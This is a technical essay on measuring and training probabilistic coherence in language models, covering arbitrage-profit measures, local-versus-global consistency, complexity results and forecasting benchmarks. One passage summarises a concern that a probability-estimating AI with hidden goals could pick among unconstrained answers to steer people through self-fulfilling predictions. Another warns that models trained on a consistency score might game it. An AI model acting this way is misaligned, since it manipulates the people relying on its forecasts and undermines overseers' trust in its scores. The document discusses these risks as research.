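A spanning set determines what an unprobed credence should be, but the model may not give that credence. Suppose a model is trained on A, B and "A and B", and answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a new session, it answers 0.75 for "A or B" instead of the 0.6 those answers imply. The three trained answers are still coherent with each other. Deriving 0.6 from them assumes that all the answers come from one probability distribution, and the model may not have used one.

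A spanning set with no redundant questions is also a poor choice for training, because an incoherence penalty acts only where answers can contradict each other. The credences in A, B and "A and B" only have to satisfy inequalities, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. If a model is coherent, its credence in "A or B" follows from those three, but asking for it adds an equation, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), that an incoherent model will probably break.

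Training may still improve answers to queries it didn't include, since learning to handle "or" correctly in some sentences may help in others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system for estimating the probability of natural-language statements, and relies on the compositional structure of language to generalise to queries absent from the training data. But it treats generalisation to unseen domains as an empirical premise, not a proven result, and its formal accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

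Andrews and Sarkar provide some evidence that a model can have the ability to answer coherently without using it. When they asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fourteen questions about a stock's next-day return in separate sessions, a bettor could use the answers to guarantee a profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. With all fourteen questions in one query, the profit fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce. The model can evidently make these answers consistent when it sees all the questions, but this doesn't show that it has a single distribution to consult when it sees only one question.

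### Every pair can pass while the whole fails

Credences are locally consistent if every small group of related credences is coherent on its own. This doesn't guarantee that all of them are coherent together, so when a full spanning set is too large to check, testers can't establish overall coherence by checking only small groups of propositions.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to each of A, B and C, and 0 to each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". Its credences about any two of the three propositions are coherent. For A and B, it could be giving half the weight to worlds where A is true and B is false, and half to worlds where B is true and A is false. But its credences about all three are incoherent, because they require exactly one proposition in each pair to be true. At least two of the three must have the same truth value, so no world meets this requirement.

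A bettor can exploit this by selling one-unit bets on A, B and C for 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5, and buying a one-unit bet on each conjunction at a price of 0.

| Number of A, B and C that are true | Received from sales | Paid out on A, B and C | Received on conjunctions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

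The bettor is certain to gain at least 0.5 on a total stake of 6, or 1/12 per unit staked. The nearest coherent credences are also 1/12 away, measured by the largest change to any one credence. Lowering the three single credences to 5/12 and raising the three conjunction credences to 1/12 makes the set coherent.

The case appears in a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960 and that Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman retell in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010). A seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three closed boxes contain gems. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted to be both full or both empty, and he always finds one full and one empty. With ordinary boxes, a suitor guessing at random would succeed one time in four.

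The contradiction can arise even when no credence is exactly 0. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.5 chance in each of three states. It gives a 0.1 chance that the first and second states will have different winners, 0.1 for the second and third, and 0.4 for the first and third. The credences about each pair of states are coherent by themselves. But whenever the first and third states differ, the second must differ from at least one of them, so the chance that the first and third differ can be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Errors like this seem quite likely in a model that judges each pair separately.

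Optimisation can even favour such errors. In an example from *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees*, a score that rewards disagreement among three variables is higher for the A, B and C assignment above than for any coherent assignment. Maximising that score under pairwise constraints alone could therefore select an assignment that no distribution can produce.

### Checking larger groups

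The natural remedy is to check triples, then groups of four, and so on. Let L₂ be the set of credences for which every pair of basic propositions has its own probability distribution, and these distributions agree wherever they overlap. L₃ imposes the same requirement on triples, and the sequence continues up to Lₙ. As *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) describes it, these sets are nested:

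L₂ ⊇ L₃ ⊇ … ⊇ Lₙ = the coherent set

Optimisation researchers call this the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, and each level is a relaxation of full coherence, meaning that it drops some of the constraints. The A, B and C assignment belongs to L₂ but not to L₃. The number of credences one has to ask for rises quickly with the level. For 20 basic propositions it grows as follows:

| Largest group | Conjunctions to ask about |
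|---|---|
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 6,195 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Dragonevskiy connects such hierarchies to betting, using a bettor who may combine bets on at most k propositions, which must form an instance of an accepted rule. The bettor can guarantee a profit if and only if the credences in at least one such group are incoherent. Raising k never reduces the largest guaranteed profit, which becomes a measure of full coherence when k covers every proposition on the list. For a fixed k, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the length of the list, so the check remains feasible.

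The two hierarchies number their levels differently, because Dragonevskiy's k counts every proposition in the bet, including conjunctions. The contradiction among A, B and C involves three basic propositions but six credences, and any five of the six are coherent. A bettor restricted to three propositions at a time would therefore find nothing to exploit, although a Sherali–Adams check on groups of three basic propositions would expose the contradiction.

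The theorem shows that a model can pass every check at level k and fail at level k + 1. Dragonevskiy infers that a model trained at one level should become coherent on new examples at that level but not at the next. This doesn't quite follow, because the theorem doesn't determine which models training will produce. Only experiments can settle whether coherence transfers to the next level.

No fixed group size is enough to catch every inconsistency. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that for any N ≥ 3 there are N(N − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in pairs but inconsistent as a whole. The proof uses N items that must all receive different labels when only N − 1 labels are available. With five guests and four hotel rooms, for instance, there are ten claims of the form "these two guests have different rooms". Any nine of these claims can be true together,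 but all ten can't.

*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) describes a general construction, originally due to Grigori Tseitin, that produces arbitrarily large sets of statements in which any fixed number can be true together but the whole set can't. In a simple case, 101 people sit at a round table and each must vote the opposite way to both neighbours. Any 100 of them can alternate between yes and no, but with all 101, at least two neighbours must vote the same way. A model that gave a probability of 0.5 to each person voting yes and 0 to each pair of neighbours both voting yes would pass a check on any 100 people.

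### The cost of checking everything

Deciding whether a list of credences is coherent is known as probabilistic satisfiability. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), George Boole first posed this problem in the nineteenth century, and it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given suitable evidence, where "quickly" means in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. No quick method exists for NP-complete problems unless P = NP.

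*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains why deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because coherent credences always have a small witness that can be checked quickly. If credences in 30 propositions are coherent, some distribution that gives positive weight to at most 31 worlds produces them, however many worlds there are in total. The problem is also at least as hard as logical satisfiability, because credences that are all 1 are coherent exactly when all the propositions can be true together.

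*On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* covers statements that each join at most two basic propositions or their negations, such as "A or not B". Even for statements this simple, deciding whether probabilities for them are coherent is NP-hard, although deciding whether the statements can all be true is easy.

The lists of linear rules in use today can't be extended to guarantee coherence across many propositions without becoming unmanageably long. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no list of polynomial size can guarantee that probabilities for groups of two or more propositions come from a single distribution. *A Short Proof that the Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope Grows Exponentially* (2013) proves a similar result for pairs without assuming that P ≠ NP. Any system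 of linear inequalities that exactly describes the coherent credences in n propositions and their pairwise conjunctions needs at least 1.5^n inequalities, even with extra variables. For 20 propositions that is about 3,300, which a computer can handle, but for 100 it is about 4 × 10^17.

A program can have fully coherent credences in everything built from a set of basic propositions while using very little computation per answer. It can store 1,000 possible worlds, each a list of which basic propositions are true, and answer every question with the share of those worlds in which the proposition is true. Dragonevskiy's conclusion from the NP-completeness result, that any agent with limited resources can be coherent only up to some level of the hierarchy, therefore seems too strong. The hardness results concern checking credences that somebody else supplies.

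The program needs worlds that are logically possible, though, and finding even one can be a hard satisfiability problem if the basic propositions have complicated logical relations. Its answers may also be inaccurate, since 1,000 worlds can represent only a crude distribution. So the complexity results give a good reason to expect trade-offs, but they don't prove that a limited model must be incoherent.

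Complexity is also less of a problem in training than the theory might suggest. Dragonevskiy generates questions from templates, so the possible worlds for each small group are known in advance. Andrews and Sarkar can compute exact profits for their largest set because it has only 256 outcomes. Complexity becomes a serious obstacle when questions come from free text and involve many loosely related propositions.

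### When local checks are enough

Some arrangements of questions have no room for a hidden contradiction. Suppose we ask about A and B together, and about B and C together, but never about A and C. If the two groups agree on the credence in B, a distribution over all three always exists. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes the construction as "gluing" the two distributions at their intersection:

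weight(a, b, c) = p(a, b) × p(b, c) / p(b)

Here a, b and c stand for the truth values of the three propositions, and combinations where p(b) is zero get no weight. In the earlier example, A and B always differ, and so do B and C. Gluing gives a weight of 0.5 each to the world where A and C are true and B is false, and the world where only B is true. So "A and C" gets a credence of 0.5, and the contradiction appeared only because the model gave it 0.

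Vorob'ev characterised all such arrangements in 1962. Each group of propositions that we ask about together is a cluster. The arrangement is acyclic if we can add the clusters one at a time so that any propositions a new cluster shares with earlier ones all belong to a single earlier cluster. Chains and branching trees of pairs are acyclic, but a closed ring of three or more pairs isn't. Atserias and Kolaitis prove the modern form of the result, which is that agreement between every two clusters guarantees overall consistency if and only if the arrangement is acyclic. In any other arrangement, some choice of probabilities agrees between every two clusters but is inconsistent overall.

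Treewidth measures how far an arrangement is from a tree. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring, and n − 1 when all n propositions are linked to each other. *LP approximations to mixed-integer polynomial optimization problems* (2015) reviews results showing that a low level of the hierarchy is exact when the treewidth is low. *Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope* (2018) shows that the number of inequalities needed for a complete check grows exponentially with treewidth, but only polynomially with the number of propositions. A thousand propositions in a chain are therefore much easier to check than fifty that are all linked to each other. People often use pairwise checks on arrangements with loops anyway. *Convex relaxations for large-scale graphically structured nonconvex problems with spherical constraints* (2023) does this and notes that the guarantee no longer applies.

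This also suggests how to expose the contradiction among the 101 voters. Questions about neighbours alone form one long ring. Adding the 98 questions that pair the first person with each non-neighbour divides the ring into 99 triangles. The triangles form an acyclic arrangement, so if each were coherent, they would combine into a joint distribution for all 101 voters. No such distribution exists, so at least one triangle must be incoherent, whatever the model answers to the new questions. Checking groups of three is therefore enough to catch the error, which checking groups of 100 had missed before these questions were added.

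But the failure may be hard to see. The model's answers could drift around the table so gradually that each triangle violates its constraint by only about 0.01. A tester who ignored violations smaller than 0.02 would pass every triangle.

### Choosing the questions

These results support training on larger groups rather than pairs, as far as the number of available questions allows. Triples can reveal contradictions that pairs miss, such as the one in the election example, but each further increase in group size requires more questions. With only a few thousand questions, a trainer might do better to cover all the triples than a small fraction of the larger groups.

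The amount of incoherence that a set of questions reveals depends on how the questions connect as well as how many there are. Andrews and Sarkar tested sets of eight questions about two stocks. Every set asks for the probability that the first stock's return will fall in each of four ranges, and for four joint probabilities that also specify the second stock's range. In a "linked" set, the four joint probabilities divide up a single range of the first stock, so they must add up to the probability that the model stated for that range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint probability belongs to a different range, so they don't have to add up to any stated probability. Although both kinds of set contain the same number of questions, the guaranteed profit was higher in the linked sets by about 0.001 per unit staked, and by about 0.002 in a similar comparison across two days. Both differences are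 small, but the second is about as large as the average guaranteed profit on the fourteen next-day questions.

Different query families should include the same propositions. If all the negation questions are about rivers and all the conjunction questions are about court cases, training will never expose a conflict between the two rules. It is better for one proposition to appear in a negation pair, a conjunction and a paraphrase, so that the model's credence in it has to satisfy several rules at once. Training on the families one after another is riskier, because correcting the credences for negations can make the model assign different credences to paraphrases that previously had equal ones.

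Choosing the groups at random helps avoid systematic gaps. If a fixed list covers only neighbouring pairs, a model can be consistent on every listed pair and still keep the same long-range contradiction throughout training. Random groups drawn from a common pool of propositions will sometimes include the pair that closes a loop. Dragonevskiy's training design fills several rule patterns with fictional and real content and calls for larger groups as training proceeds. The actual training runs, however, penalised only pairs.

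## Measuring incoherence in current models

Researchers measure incoherence in language models in two main ways. In both, they treat a model's credences as betting prices and calculate how much a bettor could win for certain. The prices stay fixed in one method and move as the bettor trades in the other, which changes how serious a given contradiction appears.

### Profit at fixed prices

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the total stake. A one-unit bet on an event costs the model's credence in that event and pays 1 if the event occurs. The bettor can also sell such bets. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee when the sizes of all the bets add up to at most 1:

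arbitrage profit = max over bets of [ min over worlds of Σ bᵢ (tᵢ − cᵢ) ]

Here cᵢ is the credence in event i, tᵢ is 1 in worlds where the event occurs and 0 elsewhere, and bᵢ is the size of the bet, negative for a sale. This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it exactly if someone can list the possible outcomes.

One of their examples concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent daily returns. In separate sessions a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that this scaled return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore buy one unit of each narrow range and sell one unit of the wide range:

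| Scaled return | Gain on "−1 to 0" | Gain on "0 to 1" | Gain on selling "−1 to 1" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.4000 | 0.6167 | −0.1833 | 0.0334 |
| Anywhere else | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | 0.8167 | 0.0334 |

The bettor gains 0.0334 on three units, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

The same number measures how much the credences have to change. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 corrects the sum, and changing each by less would not. In general, the arbitrage profit equals the smallest d for which some coherent set of credences differs from the model's by at most d on each query. The profit can't exceed d because, if those coherent credences were the true probabilities, each unit staked would gain at most d on average, so the bettor couldn't be certain of gaining more. The minimax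 theorem from game theory shows that the bettor can always guarantee a profit of d.

Because of this equality, known as duality, a profit of 0.002 means that someone could make all the answers coherent without changing any by more than 0.2 percentage points. An answer rounded to four decimal places is at most 0.00005 away from its unrounded value, so by the same equality, rounding alone can't produce a profit larger than 0.00005.

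### Profit at moving prices

Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its prices as people buy and sell. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from c to p earns log p − log c if the statement is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − c) if it is false. The bettor's profit is finite even without a limit on the stake, because each trade makes the next one less attractive.

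To exploit credences in A and not A that don't sum to 1, the bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p. A higher p earns more if A is true and less if A is false, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two gains are equal. Solving for that point gives

profit = −2 log( √(c(A) × (1 − c(not A))) + √((1 − c(A)) × c(not A)) )

where log is the natural logarithm. This is also the guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score, just as Hess and Levine's measure is the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as their threshold for failing a check, comparing it to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

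The two methods rank contradictions differently:

| Credences in A and not A | Sum | Profit at fixed prices | Profit at moving prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 and 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

At fixed prices, only the size of the gap matters, whereas at moving prices a gap of 0.03 near certainty is about as serious as a gap of 0.10 in the middle of the range. Moving prices suit forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between a 1% and a 4% chance can be important, but they also make the average depend heavily on a few extreme answers. A model that is certain of both A and not A yields an infinite profit at moving prices, compared with 0.5 at fixed prices.

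The methods also combine contradictions differently. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim about rivers and its negation, and makes the same error about a court case. At fixed prices, the profit is 0.05 whether the model makes one of these errors or both, because the bettor has only one unit to stake and gains nothing by splitting it between them. At moving prices, the two profits add up. The fixed-price method therefore measures the worst contradiction in a set, not how many there are. It also makes a contradiction look smaller if it involves more events, because the bettor has to spread the stake over all of them.

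### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on one date between August and December 2025. The prompt shows the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The next day's scaled return falls into one of four ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1, and combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session. About 95% of the 365,100 answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they also used to study the effects of different prompts. Each of the other models answered the 14 questions once per stock-day.

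GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, about 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models in the study, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, 0.199. By duality, making its answers coherent on a typical stock-day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain some of the differences.

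Average Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. Brier scores probably varied little because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the history and used each event's long-run frequency as its probability would score about 0.205.

More coherent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, which would have improved their accuracy.

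Questions that link several events exposed more incoherence. Adding 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns raised the profit by about 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so part of this rise could be due to the larger number of questions. The comparison of linked and dispersed sets in the previous section kept the number of questions the same and still found higher profits in the linked sets.

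Extra information in the prompt often made the answers less coherent. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised it a lot. The researchers also inserted one of seven short notes from the person asking that had no bearing on the forecast, for example saying that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes raised the profit significantly, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

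The gut-feeling note could cause contradictions by pulling every answer towards the same number. If a model would normally give 0.4 to an event and 0.6 to its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04 and allow a profit of 0.02. A model could reasonably treat optimism, unlike the gut-feeling note, as weak evidence that the stock will rise, but it should then lower its credence in a fall by as much as it raises its credence in a rise.

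Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit on these questions was between 0.007 and 0.008, roughly four times its profit on next-day questions. The incoherence of these forecasts can be measured now, although nobody can calculate their Brier scores until the returns are known.

### Ability and habit

As noted in the previous section, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit nearly vanished when the model saw all 14 questions in one query. If the model can already answer coherently, training might only have to make it do so when the questions are asked separately.

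This goes beyond what the result shows. All 14 coherent answers follow from the probabilities of the four basic ranges, so a model that answers them together has shown that it can choose four numbers and add them correctly. To be coherent across separate sessions, it also has to arrive at the same four numbers from a different question each time, which the joint query doesn't test.

Andrews and Sarkar asked every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. Averaging the passes reduced the profit only modestly. The contradictions therefore arise mainly between different questions about the same stock, rather than from random variation in the answers to a single question.

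The profit decreased when the prompt gave the model a common starting point, the share of the previous 60 returns that fell into each range. But it increased considerably when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself and use those shares as starting estimates. Perhaps the model counted differently in different sessions, or adjusted the shares inconsistently afterwards. Asking about an event together with its complement also lowered the profit, while asking together about two events with only a loose logical connection raised it.

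Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events before they answer. For stock returns, a model could estimate the probability of each of the four ranges and then add the ones it needs. This seems learnable, since the model can already do the addition. An election question has no obvious list of outcomes, and a model that divided up the possibilities differently in each session could still contradict itself. These prompt experiments used one model and one kind of forecast, so they give limited guidance about what training would achieve elsewhere.

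### Earlier measurements

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as whether it would be rainy or cold, and half concerned politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

c(A) + c(B and not A) − c(A or B)

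The more plus terms a sum had relative to minus terms, the further above zero it tended to be, a pattern psychologists had already found in people. One explanation is that both people and models shrink their answers towards 0.5. Suppose a model reports 0.1 plus 0.8 times an underlying coherent credence. If its underlying credences in the three propositions above are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, it reports 0.50, 0.18 and 0.58, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero.

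Some checks can't detect this kind of error. Shrunken credences in A and not A still sum to 1, and shrunken credences in general still satisfy c(A) + c(B) = c(A or B) + c(A and B), because shrinkage adds the same amount to both sides. Shrinkage can't explain all incoherence, though. In the stock example above, the credences in the two narrow ranges add up to too little, whereas shrinkage would make them add up to too much.

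Larger models deviated less in both the GPT and LLaMA families, but none was fully coherent. Paleka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the models available in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets. It failed only 24% of the checks on whether the probability of a conjunction fell within the required limits, but these checks are easier to pass by chance because they allow a range of answers.

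They also compared each check with forecasting accuracy on 242 prediction-market questions and 1,000 questions they generated from news articles. This table gives the correlation between forecasters' average profit at moving prices and their Brier scores. A positive number means more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and not A sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
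| Paraphrases get equal credences | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A is no likelier than what it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| c(A) + c(B) = c(A or B) + c(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Product rule for two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
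| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rules predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, while the correlation for negation changed sign between them. These correlations are imprecise because Paleka and colleagues plot only 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions, and several are the same model with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Even if all 14 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.86.

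### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

Better models may simply be better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, they report that forecasters' error rates on the college part of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The correlations for all the consistency rules together were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. An alternative measure of incoherence, based on how far the answers lie from those of a forecaster who samples possible worlds, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

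Part of the correlation has a direct mathematical cause. If the arbitrage profit is d, every coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's answers by at least d on some event, so moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total Brier score by at least d². For Mistral Small 3.2, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.003 in the average score over the 14 events, whatever the stocks did. That is around a seventh of the difference between the best and worst Brier scores in the study. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is almost zero.

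A similar effect appears across questions within a single model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found larger errors on questions where a model's direct answer disagreed more with the answer implied by its other credences. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. These disagreements can warn of errors, but they don't show which answer to change.

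The accuracy of revised forecasts depends more on how they are revised than on whether they become fully coherent. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of revising the same forecasts. Projection onto the coherent set removed every measured violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but worsened the score by 4%. Averaging ten independent runs removed only about half of the violations, but improved the score by 6.6%, more than projection did.

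One model can be more accurate than another but less coherent. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on 1,000 small artificial worlds whose correct probabilities could be calculated exactly. A system called Kev was more accurate overall than one called Jev when asked for a full distribution over outcomes. But the sum of Kev's credences in an event and its complement differed from 1 by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for Jev.

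Training models to forecast better can also make them more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 forecasting questions with known outcomes, rewarding them for accuracy and calibration but not for consistency. The models improved greatly on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks for long-term forecasts.

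Finally, some models pass a check for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In experiments by Matta and colleagues, a model that was nearly certain of all its answers came close to satisfying the product rule, because 1 × 1 = 1. Its stated confidences missed the rule by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for confidences based on repeated sampling. But its stated confidences in its different answers to one question, which should have summed to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average.

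### Using the measures for training

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using arbitrage profit to train models as well as test them. A trainer would generate events with known logical relations, ask the model for their probabilities, and penalise it in proportion to the guaranteed profit. This doesn't require knowing what happened, so the training questions could concern the distant future or invented situations.

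The argument for using this penalty instead of a list of separate rules is that it detects any incoherence among the answers tested. De Finetti's result on guaranteed losses implies that if the penalty is zero, those answers are coherent. This guarantee doesn't cover answers to other questions. Andrews makes parallel proposals for choices between goods and for investments under uncertainty, where similar theorems establish when a set of choices could come from a consistent decision-maker.

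When only one combination of bets is best, training on the penalty would correct only the worst contradiction in the set at each step. A small change to a credence then affects the profit in proportion to the size of the bet on that event. In the stock example, training would raise the credences in the two narrow ranges, lower the one in the wide range, and leave the other eleven answers alone. A trainer might therefore do better to calculate the profit for many small groups of questions than for one large group, although small groups can miss contradictions that involve many events.

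Andrews presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals, since a model's probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure might learn to score well on it without forecasting any better. In their experiment, adjusting a model's answers to be more consistent with one rule didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. The correlations between coherence and accuracy come from models trained for other purposes, and could weaken if coherence became a training target.

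Both papers suggest using an adversary to make the measure harder to game. In Andrews's version, a second model would use earlier penalties to propose new questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. It could also reword the same question, so that differences between answers to the paraphrases would count as violations. Andrews recommends giving the first model a fixed role within each batch, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities when playing two different characters.

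## Conditional and temporal queries

Negation and conjunction checks compare credences based on the same information. Conditional questions are about the credences a model would have with more information, and temporal questions are about how its credences should change as it learns. Both are harder, because the model has to judge how strongly one proposition bears on another and use the same judgment in every session.

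### The product rule and the law of total probability

The product rule, c(Z) × c(X given Z) = c(X and Z), leads directly to the law of total probability. X can be true either with Z or without it, so c(X) = c(X and Z) + c(X and not Z). Applying the product rule to each term gives

c(X) = c(Z) × c(X given Z) + c(not Z) × c(X given not Z)

This is the equation behind Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check. A model can break both rules while passing every simpler test. Suppose it gives these answers about a factory and its largest customer:

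| Proposition | Credence | Credence in the negation |
|---|---|---|
| The factory closes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The customer leaves | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both happen | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The factory closes, given that the customer leaves | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The factory closes, given that the customer stays | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every row sums to 1, and the credence in "both" is between its limits of 0 and 0.4. But the product rule requires 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for "both", and the law of total probability requires 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 for the factory closing.

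The first three rows are coherent with each other. They imply that the factory has a 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 chance of closing if the customer leaves and a 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 chance if the customer stays, so the customer's decision makes no difference. But the last two rows imply that it makes a very large difference. Training that penalised only negation and conjunction errors would have nothing to correct here.

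### Conditions with probability zero

If c(Z) is 0, the product rule reduces to 0 × c(X given Z) = 0, which is true for any value of c(X given Z). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats this lack of constraint as a safety problem for Scientist AI, its proposed system for estimating probabilities without pursuing goals. If several answers satisfy the training objective equally well, something other than the evidence must decide between them. A system that had acquired hidden goals could choose among them to influence people, for example by making a prediction that comes true because people act on it.

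This could affect questions people want to ask for safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the AI's output had no effect on the world, perhaps because someone deleted it immediately. If that scenario contradicts the system's training data, any answer could count as valid. They recommend keeping questions free of contradictions and having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer could cause harm.

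Very unlikely conditions are almost as troublesome for consistency training as impossible ones. If c(Z) is 0.001, changing c(X given Z) from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the product c(Z) × c(X given Z) by only 0.0008, so a squared penalty on the product would barely change. A trainer could instead compare c(X given Z) with the ratio c(X and Z)/c(Z), but then a tiny error in either credence would change the ratio greatly.

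### Three requirements about time

The word "temporal" covers three requirements. The rule for nested deadlines compares credences held at the same moment, so it doesn't involve learning. The martingale property concerns learning, but it constrains only the average of the expected later credences. The third requirement is that the model's actual updates match its stated conditional probabilities. To test this, one can ask the model for the probability of rain given that Friday's forecast predicts rain, then put that forecast in the prompt of a new session, ask for the probability of rain, and compare the two answers.

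Suppose three models each give rain a credence of 0.5, and each expect a forecast of rain with probability 0.5. All three say that their credence in rain would be 0.8 given a forecast of rain and 0.2 given a forecast of dry weather. Their actual updates differ:

| | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of dry weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
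| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Models 1 and 2 both satisfy the martingale property, but Model 2 ignores the forecast, and only Model 1 updates to match its conditional answers. A model that obeys the law of total probability and updates to match its conditional answers will satisfy the martingale property, but the reverse isn't true. Passing a martingale test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses information properly.

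### Betting across time

The betting argument for the martingale property is called a diachronic Dutch book. It describes a series of bets that each seem fair to the forecaster when offered but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic version.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a credence of 0.6 today. It expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2 after Friday's forecast, with equal probability, so its expected later credence is only 0.5. A bettor sells it a one-unit bet on rain for 0.6. The bettor also buys a contract from it that pays 0.8 if the forecast predicts rain and 0.2 otherwise, for which 0.5 is a fair price. On Friday, the bettor uses the contract's payout to buy back the bet on rain:

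| Transaction | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet on rain today | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Buy the contract today | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Collect the contract's payout on Friday | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Buy back the bet on Friday | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Profit | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The bettor makes 0.1 before anyone knows whether it will rain. This works only if the bettor knows in advance how the forecaster will respond to each forecast. That is hard to know about a person, but a tester can run a language model on both forecasts.

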